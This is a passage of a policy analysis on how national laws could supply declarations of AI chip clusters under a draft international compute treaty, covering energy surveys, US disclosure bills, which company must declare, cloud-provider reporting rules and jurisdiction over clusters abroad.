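The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Energy Department, has had trouble counting data centers. It ran a pilot survey of 50 of them as part of its 2018 study of commercial buildings, and only 26% responded. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) also attributes the difficulty to the lack of a "frame", a complete list of data centers from which to draw a sample. The agency had used a commercial property database instead. A treaty authority would also start without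 a complete list.

In early 2024 the EIA tried to make cryptocurrency miners report their electricity use. It used an emergency procedure that skips the usual public comments. A mining company and a trade group sued in Texas, a federal judge halted the survey, and the agency agreed to destroy the answers it had already collected.

The EIA (2026) has since moved more carefully, starting three voluntary pilots in March 2026 in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area. It identified 196 companies and sought figures on at least one data center from each. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), who had joined Senator Josh Hawley in pressing for a compulsory survey, objected that the pilots covered only a fraction of the country's data centers. The EIA said a compulsory survey would follow.

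The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a data center energy survey on November 27, 2026. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, describes a yearly form, EIA-872, for data centers with a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt, starting in 2027. The form would cover separate buildings, clearly marked-off parts of buildings, and campuses that share power and cooling. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of filers at about 1,400.

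Anyone who wants the form to include a chip count can ask for one until comments on the proposal close on January 26, 2027. The EIA might have the power to add it, because a 1974 law lets the Energy Department demand information from major energy consumers, and the number of AI chips in a building accounts for much of its electricity use. Serial numbers would be much harder to justify as energy data, and two AI servers would not make a hospital a major energy consumer.

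Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people must normally allow 60 days for comments and then send the form to the White House budget office, which has up to 60 days to decide. Those two steps could use up all 120 days in the MIRI draft treaty before any company received the form. Congress should probably exempt the compute declaration from the act.

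#### Information from utilities

Electricity suppliers can also report on data centers, and they have less reason than operators to understate a site's size. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of utilities. 商傳媒 reports that federal regulators have also approved a plan for utilities to list customers that use 50 megawatts or more, including those on the large eastern grid run by PJM.

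Utility records could reveal a large site whose operator had not filed a declaration. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor power consumption for this purpose. The method is weaker for sites that generate their own electricity, such as the Memphis data center that ran dozens of gas turbines, according to Saxena's *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data* (2026). It would also be nearly useless near MIRI's threshold, because 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, no more than a busy restaurant kitchen.

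#### The Texas audit

The Texas survey has had the best response of any described here. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking a connection to the state's main grid. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) describes a survey of more than 250 questions for 247 projects of at least 75 megawatts and 214 projects between 25 and 75 megawatts. The survey included a section on ownership and controlling interests, and a signed statement that the answers were accurate. Ed Hirs, an energy specialist at the University of Houston, predicted that developers would find it "very, very intrusive".

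By early December, 95% of the projects had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Data-center developers had ignored earlier state surveys about water. They probably replied this time because they wanted electricity, and the governor had paused approvals for new large projects until the audit was complete.

A compute treaty could use similar leverage, for example by blocking chip deliveries to sites that have not filed. This would work better on companies that are still growing than on those that already have all the chips they want.

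Developers were much less willing to make their answers public. Only six projects had agreed to publication, so the grid operator replaced exact coordinates with county names.

### The disclosure bills of 2026

H.R. 9183 is the Beyer and Barragán bill with the 50-megawatt threshold. Its Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), would have operators report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on energy, water, pollution, noise and electronic waste. The EPA would write the detailed requirements, with no deadline for finishing them, and publish most of the reports.

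The bill would require operators to report, among other things, "performance per watt". A treaty authority could multiply this by a site's power use to get the site's total computing capacity, but only if the EPA defined performance as operations per second, which the bill doesn't require.

The 50-megawatt threshold is a bigger problem. Satellites can find most sites that large, so the bill would mostly produce reports on sites that foreign governments could find themselves. The EU regulation and the proposed American survey are more useful because they cover sites between 500 kilowatts and 10 megawatts, which satellites often miss. The threshold also leaves out some very large sites, such as one Saxena mentions, a data center under construction in Vernon, California, with 49.5 megawatts of secured capacity, enough for something like 50,000 H100s. Its developer may have had other reasons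 for choosing that figure, but a treaty threshold would give owners a strong reason to stay just below it.

Eugene Vindman's H.R. 10950, the Data Center Oversight Act, would have the EIA collect and publish information on proposed as well as existing data centers, according to Edwards. The information on proposed sites would give a treaty authority notice of a building before any chips arrived. However, the bill's purpose is far from arms control. Companies would also have to say whether union workers built the site, whether the owner had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials, and whether a school or home was within 1,000 feet. Companies that failed to comply could be fined up to $1 million a day.

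Two bills called the Data Center Transparency Act would help least. The House version dates from January 2026, and Senators John Curtis and Lisa Blunt Rochester later introduced the Senate version. Under the Senate bill, as KSL describes it, the EPA would report every three months on water use and emissions, and the EIA would report at least every six months on electricity. Both agencies would report national totals, from which a treaty body could not learn where any cluster was.

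Representative Greg Landsman plans to combine his data-center proposals, including disclosure of water use, in one "mega" bill in the Congress that begins on January 3, 2027, according to *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026). A chip count could also be added to that bill.

### Extending energy reports or writing a separate law

The best argument for using energy reports is that they provide a list of data centers, which the EIA had trouble compiling in 2018. Such a list takes a long time to build, and the EU already has a partial one with contact details, along with a working website and officials in each country who answer questions. If the American survey goes ahead, the United States will have about 1,400 filers who are used to completing a yearly form. A national authority could write to all of them in the first week.

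A list of data centers drawn from energy reports would cover some clusters that are too small to meet the reporting thresholds themselves, because the thresholds apply to whole buildings. A start-up with 24 H100s uses far too little power to have to report, but if it rents space in a 5-megawatt colocation site, that site is on the list. The list would still miss clusters in offices, hospitals and university basements, which the authority would have to trace through sales records.

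The arguments against relying on the energy laws themselves are stronger. Annual averages are enough for publishing electricity use, but an inspector needs to know what is in the building this month. The building's operator usually fills in the energy form and can read the meters, but may never have seen a list of the chips. Energy laws also aim to inform the public, and companies willing to tell a government office in confidence where their chips are might refuse to report it on a form that could be published.

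Legal limits also apply to sharing the information. The 2024 regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep individual reports confidential, so sending them to a treaty body would require an amendment, and possibly a decision about whether the EU or its members have the power to do so. In the United States, if the EIA promised to use the answers only for statistics, as it does in some surveys, the Commerce Department would have no more access to them than it has to census answers. A compute statute could order the EIA to share only the names and addresses.

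Combining the two purposes could also reduce energy reporting. Only about a third of European operators file now, and some of the others would have a new reason not to if the same form could lead to an inspection or a limit on their chips.

A separate chip declaration, sent first to the addresses on the energy lists, would therefore be better than a longer energy form. Every listed site would have to reply, and those with no AI chips could say so in one line. The authority could then distinguish sites without AI chips from sites that had ignored the letter, which it cannot do from the energy reports. At a colocation site, the letter would go to the landlord, who may need to ask dozens of customers before answering.

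## Who must declare: landlord, cloud provider or tenant

A declaration law has to make one or more companies responsible for filing. A colocation landlord may not know which chips are in its building, and the customer who does know may have leased them from investors and rented most of them to somebody else. No country has settled who must file under a compute treaty. The nearest guidance comes from American environmental and export law, and from a January 2024 Commerce Department proposal that would have made cloud providers report on their customers.

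### Owners, operators and tenants

The owner of a cluster is the company with legal title to the chips. The operator is the company whose staff install, connect and repair them. A tenant rents space from a colocation landlord or computers from a cloud provider. One company can have several roles. Google owns, operates and uses the clusters in many of its own data centers, so there is little doubt about who must declare them. A cloud provider that rents space in someone else's building is a tenant and also has tenants of its own.

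The campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses has a different company in almost every role. Lancium, an energy company, developed the site. A joint venture between the builder Crusoe and two investment firms owns the first buildings. Oracle rents them, and press reports in May 2025 said it would fill them with about $40 billion of Nvidia chips. OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle. If a law required "the data center company" to report, at least three firms could argue that the phrase meant one of the others.

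Financing can add another party. According to press reports in October 2025, investors were setting up a company to buy Nvidia chips for xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis and rent them to xAI for five years.

In an invented example, a property company in Iowa owns a hall with 4 megawatts of power. Investors have set up a financing vehicle, a company with no staff, which owns 2,048 H100s in 256 eight-chip servers and leases them to a cloud provider for four years. The cloud provider rents the hall and runs the servers. An AI developer has 1,600 of the chips on a one-year contract, and about 30 smaller customers rent the other 448 by the hour. All the companies are American. The correct register entry is 2,048 H100s at one address, with their serial numbers and the links between them.

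### What each company knows

The table shows what each company in the example would typically know, though contracts vary. The costs are rough guesses that allow ten hours for each quarterly update.

| | Property company | Financing vehicle | Cloud provider | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Exact address | Delivery address | Exact address | Often only a region |
| Power | Total for the hall | Nothing | Use by each server | Nothing |
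| Chip count | Number of racks, not their contents | Type and number it paid for | Current inventory with serial numbers | The 1,600 it rents |
| Network | Cables entering the hall | Equipment it paid for | Every link | Speeds between its own machines |
| Workload | Nothing | Nothing | Who rents what, and for how long | Everything about its own jobs |
| What it can verify | Whether the declared chips fit the power use | Whether they match the invoices | Whether each chip is there | How much computation its own jobs used |
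| Cost of asking | A few hours for power and customer names, far more for a chip count | A few hours for invoices, more for a site visit | About 40 hours a year | Low for its own jobs |

Only the cloud provider could complete the treaty register from its own records. The provider needs an up-to-date inventory anyway, to replace failed chips and bill its customers.

The developer knows what the chips are doing, but the provider usually can't see this. BSA (2024), a trade association of software companies that includes Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, told the Commerce Department that many providers deliberately limit their access to customers' data, and that contracts often forbid them to look. But a provider knows how many chips each customer has and for how long, so it can calculate the most computing the customer could do. On the MIRI drafters' assumptions, 1,600 H100s would reach the draft's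 ceiling of 10^24 operations in just over seven days.

The property company's electricity meter can be used as a rough check on the provider's declaration. The 256 servers draw at most about 2.6 megawatts. The same power could run newer racks with the computing capacity of about 3,700 H100s, so meter readings would show that a declaration of 500 chips was wrong, but would not reveal an error of a fifth.

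The financing vehicle has no staff, but it has the invoices for the chips, and American lenders usually record their claims on equipment in a public state register, sometimes with serial numbers. It also has a reason to track where the chips are, because they are nearly all it owns.

### One duty on whoever controls the chips

The simplest rule would put the whole duty to declare hardware on the company that controls the chips, which in the example is the cloud provider. That company has the information and learns of changes the day they happen, which matters for a register that states update every 90 days. If an entry were wrong, the national authority would know whom to contact. Each chip would also have only one declarant, so nobody would have to reconcile four declarations of the same cluster. Similarly, under the chemical treaty, the operator of the site that processes a chemical declares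 it, whoever owns the material.

The controller is better defined as the company that directs the everyday physical work of installing, connecting and repairing the servers than as a company that can do what it likes with the chips. Under the second definition, the example would have no controller, because the financing vehicle's lease may forbid the provider to move the chips without consent, and the property company can cut off the power. Under the first, a developer that hired the landlord's technicians to install, connect and repair servers in its own racks would still be the controller, because the technicians would be following its instructions.

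The company that controls the chips also has the most to gain from leaving some out. If it omitted 500 chips and nobody else had to report, the authority would have nothing to compare with the declaration. This is the best objection to placing the duty on one company, but answering it doesn't require a second full declaration. The authority could request the financing vehicle's invoices and the property company's power figures, either when it had doubts or for a random sample of sites.

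A duty on the controller alone also fails when the controller has never heard of the law, which might be true of a university department with three servers in a rented cage. And the duty does not cover how the chips are used, so a provider can declare every chip accurately while a customer trains a forbidden model on them.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department tried to get information from cloud providers about how customers used their servers. Its proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), combined President Trump's January 2021 order on foreign hackers who rent American servers with President Biden's October 2023 order on foreign customers who train powerful AI models on them. The rule covered infrastructure as a service, meaning rented computers on which customers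 run whatever software they choose.

Providers would have had to set up customer identification programs, much as banks do, and collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would then have verified the identity of foreign customers and of any foreigner who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. American resellers would have counted as providers. Foreign resellers would have needed their own programs, and a provider that learned that a reseller's program was failing would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

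The proposal also dealt with training. A provider would have had to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Knowledge included awareness that something was highly probable, as well as willful avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not protect itself by refusing to look. According to BSA, the report would have covered:

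- the customer's identity
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- its expected start and end dates
- the customer's training and cybersecurity practices

The Bureau left the technical definition of a "large" model to later rules. It estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The higher figure adds every American telecommunications reseller to 25 core providers, although the Bureau thought most resellers did not sell computing.

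In the Iowa example the developer is American, so the provider would have recorded its details without verifying them and would not have reported its training. If the developer had been foreign, the Bureau would have learned about the customer and the training run, but the provider would not have had to state the number of chips in the hall in the basic report. The proposal was therefore closer to the training reports in Article IV of the MIRI draft than to the hardware register in Article V.

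#### The industry's objections

The Bureau received 522 comments, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Eleven associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, signed CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which called the training reports "not practically implementable". The associations argued that providers do not readily have information about their customers' training or cybersecurity practices. They asked the department to split the rule in two so that it could rework the AI part separately.

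This objection is convincing for training practices, which a provider would have to learn about from the customer, but much weaker for the number of chips and hours, which appear on the customer's bill. BSA suggested a threshold based on computation, such as 10^26 operations, as a more objective benchmark than the proposal's criteria. It admitted that such a threshold could be too broad, because a provider can't tell what a customer is using a large cluster for.

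The associations also doubted that identity checks would stop criminals, who would supply false details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), from outside the industry, similarly stressed the drawbacks of identity checks for deterring abuse. The argument is a good one for a hacker who rents one small server for a weekend. But a customer who wants 1,600 H100s usually negotiates a contract and pays a large bill, which would make a false identity harder to maintain.

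BSA argued that the reports would have violated the Stored Communications Act of 1986 because they included names, payment details and internet addresses that the act protects. The act restricts what providers may tell the government about their customers without a subpoena, court order or warrant. It seems to be a much smaller obstacle to a hardware register, since the number of chips in a hall is a fact about the provider's own equipment. Congress could write an exception for customer names into the compute statute. The act also allows some disclosures with the customer's consent, which providers could obtain through their contracts.

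BSA proposed an alternative that would suit a treaty well: foreign customers who used more than a set amount of computation would report to the government themselves, and the provider would only check that they had. BSA also wanted governments to build an international framework in which developers report computation to their home governments and partner governments share the information. This is close to the two-step reporting in the MIRI draft.

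As far as public records show, the Commerce Department never finalized its proposal to require identity checks and training reports from cloud providers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed and not enacted. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction to require the training reports. Trump's own 2021 order, which called for the identity checks, did not depend on Biden's.

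### Sharing the duty

The companies in the example could also divide the declaration. The property company would report the address, the power and its customers, the cloud provider would report the chips, and the developer would report its training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. The developer's report helps with the first check, and the property company's customer list helps with the second. But three partial reports can fail to match, and a missing one may look like another company's mistake, so each site would need a reference number for all three companies to quote.

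Joint liability would give all the companies a reason to make sure that one of them filed. Under American environmental law, for example, factories report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. If the owner and operator are different companies, only one has to file, but the agency can hold both liable if neither does. An owner whose only interest is the real estate is exempt. A similar rule for chips would exempt the property company and make the financing vehicle liable alongside the provider. The vehicle's investors would then insist on seeing the filing receipt, at no cost to the government. But they would also be responsible for serial numbers that they could not check without sending someone to the site, and would probably charge more for the lease. Limiting their liability to cases in which nobody filed would be fairer than holding them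 responsible for every error.

A fallback duty on the landlord would deal with controllers who don't know about the law. The landlord would tell every customer about the duty to declare and ask for a filing receipt or a statement that the customer had no covered cluster. If a customer did not reply within, say, 30 days, the landlord would give the authority the customer's name and contracted power, without having to guess the number of chips. European landlords already file energy reports for whole buildings, and export law is pushing landlords to learn more about their tenants' hardware. A 2026 advisory on Mondaq, a legal news site, warned that data centers hosting tenants' AI servers could no longer assume that American export controls did not concern them. It recommended that they know which chips they host, who owns them and who uses them.

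The fallback also helps three unrelated companies that share a building and don't know that their eight-chip servers together make up a covered cluster. A compute treaty could not safely let unrelated businesses on one site count separately, as American toxic-chemical rules do, because cooperating companies could use the exemption to hide a large cluster. The landlord could instead add up the AI servers that its customers report and notify them all when the total passed the threshold.

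For the Iowa hall, it is probably best to give the cloud provider the main duty to declare and the property company a fallback duty. The developer would report its own training runs, and the provider would check that it had. The financing vehicle would file nothing unless the authority asked for its invoices or the provider failed to file. Most offices and universities have no colocation landlord, so the fallback would not cover their clusters.

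### Double counting

If the law required every company with an interest in the Iowa cluster to declare it, and all of them knew the numbers, the property company, the financing vehicle and the cloud provider would each report 2,048 chips and the developer 1,600. The register would then show 7,744 chips instead of 2,048.

A register that counts some chips twice is a problem for treaty partners as well as statisticians, because a government could later delete several thousand real chips and describe the change as the removal of duplicates. Serial numbers prevent this if the authority rejects any number that already appears in another declaration until the two companies have explained the overlap. For chips without usable serial numbers, the site reference and rack position could serve the same purpose.

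If the statute allowed either the provider or the financing vehicle to file, each might assume that the other had done it. Joint liability reduces this risk, but it would be simpler to require the controller to file unless the parties have registered someone else.

Control can also change while the chips stay where they are. If the cloud provider went bankrupt, the financing vehicle might take the servers back and hire another company to run them. The old controller may have no staff left to file a final update, so the new one should have to file within days of taking over and name its predecessor. The authority can then close the old entry.

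### Subletting and resale

If the developer finishes a project early and sublets 400 of its chips to a start-up, the hardware entry stays the same because the cloud provider still runs the servers. But the list of users changes, and the provider may not find out. BSA told the Commerce Department that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems. The January 2024 proposal would address this by requiring each American reseller to identify its own customers, so that every company in the chain would have to know only the next one.

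Since November 19, 2026, a US export rule has required a license when a data center anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The duties fall on hardware suppliers and on companies that hold the chips after export, such as data-center operators, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

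Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center's customers are restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data center won't say, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This is a clever way to get answers, because a data center that stays silent may lose its supply of chips. A compute statute could similarly bar the sale of further chips to a controller that had not filed a declaration.

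Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. A compute statute should therefore require every lease and resale contract to include a duty to pass on this information, and override any confidentiality clause that prevents disclosure.

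The law should also explicitly cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau used to advise that this service was outside the export regulations. The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. That bill was still moving through Congress in July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

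If the cloud provider sublet part of the Iowa hall to another firm that brought its own servers, the property company would still see only one customer. Anyone who sublets space should therefore take on the landlord's fallback duty for that space.

### Bare-metal rental and short leases

In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets a whole physical server and chooses all the software on it, including the operating system. The provider should still declare the server, because its staff decide where the server stands and which cables connect it. The January 2024 proposal also treated bare-metal servers as part of the provider's service. This reasoning does not apply if the customer takes the server away or moves it to the customer's own cage, where the customer's staff look after it.

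Short leases are the best reason not to make tenants declare hardware. The 448 chips that the Iowa provider rents by the hour could have hundreds of tenants in a quarter, so a register of tenants would quickly go out of date. If the provider declares the chips instead, the declaration doesn't have to change when a customer leaves.

A customer could complete a forbidden training run on a short lease. Reaching 10^24 operations would take about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s, which would cost roughly $560,000 at $2 per chip-hour, a common price in 2025. A customer who rented all 1,600 chips could finish in a week and leave before the next update of the register. The developer would therefore have to report the run before starting it, and the provider would have to check for the report before giving access to the chips.

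The provider's check needs a sensible trigger. Supervision under the MIRI draft begins at 10^22 operations, or 2,800 chip-hours. Many ordinary rentals are that large, and most don't involve training a new model. A trigger of 28,000 chip-hours, a tenth of the ceiling, would mean far fewer checks, but oversight of smaller training runs would then depend on the developer's honesty.

Providers could also keep records of chip use for inspectors to examine later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes data centers that keep a registry of what their chips do and then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The developer's 1,600 chips in the Iowa hall could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in a year, at 280,000 chip-hours per 10^24 operations. If the developer declared only a fifth of that, the authority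 would ask whether the remaining capacity had been idle.

### A tenant spread among several providers

The developer could avoid the provider's check by renting 400 chips from each of four cloud providers. In a week, each provider would see a customer using about a quarter of the computation needed for a forbidden run. The register would be complete, because each provider would have declared its own chips, but only the developer would know how much computation it had used in total. Slow connections between the four sites would make training less efficient but not impossible, and Scher and Thiergart expect evaders to spread their training in this way.

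The November 2026 export rule adds up computing power across linked data centers, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that this includes sites linked only digitally. The rule works when one provider runs all ten buildings, but four competing providers have no reason to know that the same customer's software connects their machines, and would be reluctant to tell each other who their customers are.

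The national authority could instead add up each large customer's chip-hours, which providers would report under a common identifier such as a tax number. A developer could still rent through several subsidiaries, so the authority would need to know who owned them. The 25% ownership test from the January 2024 proposal would be a reasonable starting point, although owners could arrange their stakes to stay below it.

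A company that owns its servers could put 16 H100s in each of several colocation buildings, and no landlord would see enough of them to report the cluster. If the threshold covered all the chips a company controls, the company would still have to list every site, but sales records would be the only independent check on that list.

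## Jurisdiction over clusters abroad and foreign-owned clusters at home

Every company in the Iowa example was American, so American law plainly covered all of them. Many real clusters are in one country and owned by a company in another. If a Japanese cloud provider ran the Iowa hall, or an American provider ran a hall in Malaysia, both governments could demand a declaration, or each could leave it to the other.

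International law gives a state two main grounds for making rules about a cluster. Territorial jurisdiction covers what is located or done on its territory, and nationality jurisdiction covers its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is registered, whoever its shareholders are. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company, because only Canada could complain about harm to the company itself. By the same reasoning, a Malaysian subsidiary wholly owned by an American firm is Malaysian.

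A state may have the power to make a rule about conduct abroad without the power to enforce it there. In 1926 a French steamer hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch when he reached Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice allowed this in its 1927 *Lotus* judgment. It found that states are largely free to apply their laws to events abroad, but may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. Congress could therefore order an American company to declare its chips in Malaysia, and an American court could fine the company for refusing, but an American inspector could not enter the data center there without Malaysia's consent.

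### Territory and nationality in the chemical treaty

Industry declarations under Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention depend on where a plant is, and the American regulations apply to people and plants in the United States. A German-owned plant in Texas files with the Commerce Department, while an American-owned plant in Germany files with the German authorities.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to extend its criminal law to prohibited activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". An American chemist who made sarin in Brazil would therefore commit a crime under American law.

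The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on nationals abroad is a limited precedent for a compute register. It covers "natural persons", meaning human beings, so it doesn't require a state to reach its companies abroad. It also concerns activity that the convention forbids, such as making a nerve agent, and failing to file a form probably falls short of that. National laws treat declarations and jurisdiction abroad separately too. Botswana's act, in Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)*, has several sections on declarations and another on extraterritorial jurisdiction. Kiribati's act, in the online library PacLII, defines nationality more broadly, counting a person of Kiribati descent as a citizen.

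The Chemical Weapons Convention treats weapons differently from industrial chemicals. Article III, in the text published by the OPCW, requires a state to declare chemical weapons that it owns or possesses, and those in any place under its jurisdiction or control. If a state keeps weapons at a base it controls in another country, both states must therefore declare them. When one state has abandoned weapons in another, both must also declare them, as with the shells that Japanese forces left in China. The drafters accepted double reporting for weapons because a missing entry would have been worse.

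The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, doesn't specify whether a state's duties cover clusters on its territory or clusters its companies own. It would have each state bring the clusters "within their jurisdiction" into declared facilities, then submit a register of "their" clusters. Article II defines 20 terms, but not "jurisdiction". Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that the drafters meant more than territory. A government could read "their" clusters either way, so an annex would have to settle the meaning before states wrote national laws.

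### A foreign company's cluster on home soil

Suppose the Iowa hall's 2,048 H100s belong to a Japanese provider, and Japan and the United States have both joined the treaty. The United States needs only its territorial jurisdiction to demand the declaration, because the chips, the building and the technicians are in Iowa. A court could fine the provider and collect from its property there.

In practice, the inventory system and the managers who can sign for the company may be in Tokyo. American courts have dealt with this problem before. In 1984 a federal appeals court upheld a fine of about $1.8 million on the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami, for being slow to hand over records from the Cayman Islands, where the law restricted their disclosure. The Miami office gave the court leverage, but such a dispute can last much longer than the 90 days between updates of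 the register.

A statute could avoid most such disputes by setting two conditions for running a covered cluster in the country:

- The operator appoints a local representative who can sign declarations and receive official letters.
- The operator keeps an up-to-date copy of the inventory at the site.

The first has a precedent in the EU's AI Act, which requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The second would help most with Chinese owners. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. It is debatable whether an office that collects treaty declarations counts as a law enforcement agency, but that wouldn't matter if the inventory was already in Iowa.

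A state's power over its territory is limited at sites that belong to foreign governments. Police may not enter an embassy without consent, and three eight-chip servers would fit in an embassy basement. Military bases raise the same issue on a larger scale. Some states have agreed to give ordinary server rooms similar protection. Estonia keeps copies of government databases in a data center in Luxembourg, which has promised to treat the room like an embassy. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in 2025 would let foreign governments run data centers there under their own law. The chemical weapons treaty's rule for weapons on a foreign base would work here. The host would report that the site exists, and the state that controls it would supply the details.

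### A home company's cluster abroad

Suppose an American company with no Malaysian subsidiary owns 4,000 H100s in a rented hall in Johor, Malaysia. Both countries have joined the treaty, and each has to decide which clusters its law covers.

| Malaysian law covers | American law covers | Where the 4,000 chips appear |
|---|---|---|
| clusters on its territory | clusters on its territory | Malaysia's register |
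| clusters on its territory | its own companies' clusters, anywhere | both registers |
| its own companies' clusters | clusters on its territory | neither register |
| its own companies' clusters | its own companies' clusters, anywhere | the American register |

In the second row, the two registers together show 8,000 chips. Neither government would notice the mistake because only the treaty body sees both registers, but matching serial numbers would expose it. The third row is worse because there are no serial numbers to match. The fourth has the right total, but a building in Malaysia is on the American register, and the United States couldn't let inspectors into it.

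If the company then sold the chips to a new Malaysian subsidiary, the chips would move to Malaysia's register in the third and fourth rows. A contract within the same corporate group would have changed the registers with no physical change to the servers.

Different filing dates can also cause double and missing entries, even if each country registers only the chips on its own territory. Suppose the United States files on March 1 and May 30, and Malaysia files on April 15. Chips that left Ohio for Johor in late February would drop off the American register on March 1 and not appear on Malaysia's until 45 days later. Chips that left on March 10 would stay on the American register until May 30 and appear on both for 45 days. The MIRI draft requires the sending and receiving governments to coordinate with the treaty body on routing, custody and receipt, so the treaty body could fix this by assigning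 each shipment to the receiving country on the day it arrives.

### Which state should ask

#### Territory alone

A register based only on territory is the simplest. A chip can be in only one country at a time, so it would have one entry, and the government that received the declaration could also inspect it. A territorial register also raises the fewest sovereignty objections, because each state regulates its own land.

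The work of filing falls mainly on international companies. A provider with clusters in 20 countries would file 80 declarations a year, which would take 800 hours at ten hours each, although a standard form from the treaty body would remove much of this work. Secrecy laws can still hinder filing when the records are at a foreign headquarters.

The best objection is that every other state has to trust the host country. A government that attracted data centers by promising little scrutiny has little reason to enforce declaration, and a company that wanted to keep a cluster undeclared would choose that country. Some host countries also have very large data-center industries and few officials to check on them.

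#### Nationality as a backstop

The home state could also require its companies to list their clusters abroad. It would send that list to the treaty body to check against the hosts' registers, not to add to the totals. Similar reporting duties already exist. For example, Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign bank accounts must report them to the Treasury every year.

A host country might resent a foreign government collecting the addresses of data centers on its soil, especially any that served its police or armed forces. Its secrecy law might also forbid the operator to report them, forcing the operator to break one country's law or the other's. States party could prevent this conflict with a treaty clause that permits operators to report hardware to another party's national authority. For sites that the host considered sensitive, the company could report only the country and the receipt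 number of its local declaration. Reporting to both governments would take little extra work, since the company would already have gathered the same facts for the host.

But a rule based on nationality alone would miss too much, because companies usually hold foreign property through local subsidiaries, which aren't nationals of the parent's country.

#### A duty on parent companies

A state could learn about clusters abroad by making parent companies at home report the clusters held by companies they control, since it can make and enforce rules for the parents. Governments already do this for statistics and tax. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis makes American companies report on foreign businesses in which they own at least 10%. Under an international tax standard, the parent of a group with yearly revenue of at least €750 million files one report at home, listing the group's revenue,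 staff and tangible assets in each country. The tax authority shares the report with other governments.

The sovereignty objection has a precedent. In June 1982 President Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries to deliver its compressors anyway, Britain gave similar orders to companies there, and Reagan lifted the ban that November. Asking a parent for a list of addresses is much milder than stopping its subsidiary's deliveries, but a host could still object that another government was indirectly regulating its companies. Secrecy is also a harder problem here, because the host's law may bar the subsidiary from sharing the information even with its parent.

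A recent American rule suggests that reporting requirements based on ownership could be costly to comply with. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended trade restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm in which they owned at least half. Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025) quotes the Bureau's warning that this created "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of other parties to a deal. Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that the Bureau suspended the rule weeks later, after trade talks with China, until November 10, 2026. A parent company declaring its subsidiaries' clusters would have an easier task, since it already knows which companies it owns, while an exporter has to investigate who owns other firms. Joint ventures would still be awkward, because under a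 50% threshold two equal partners would both report the same cluster, while three equal partners would report nothing.

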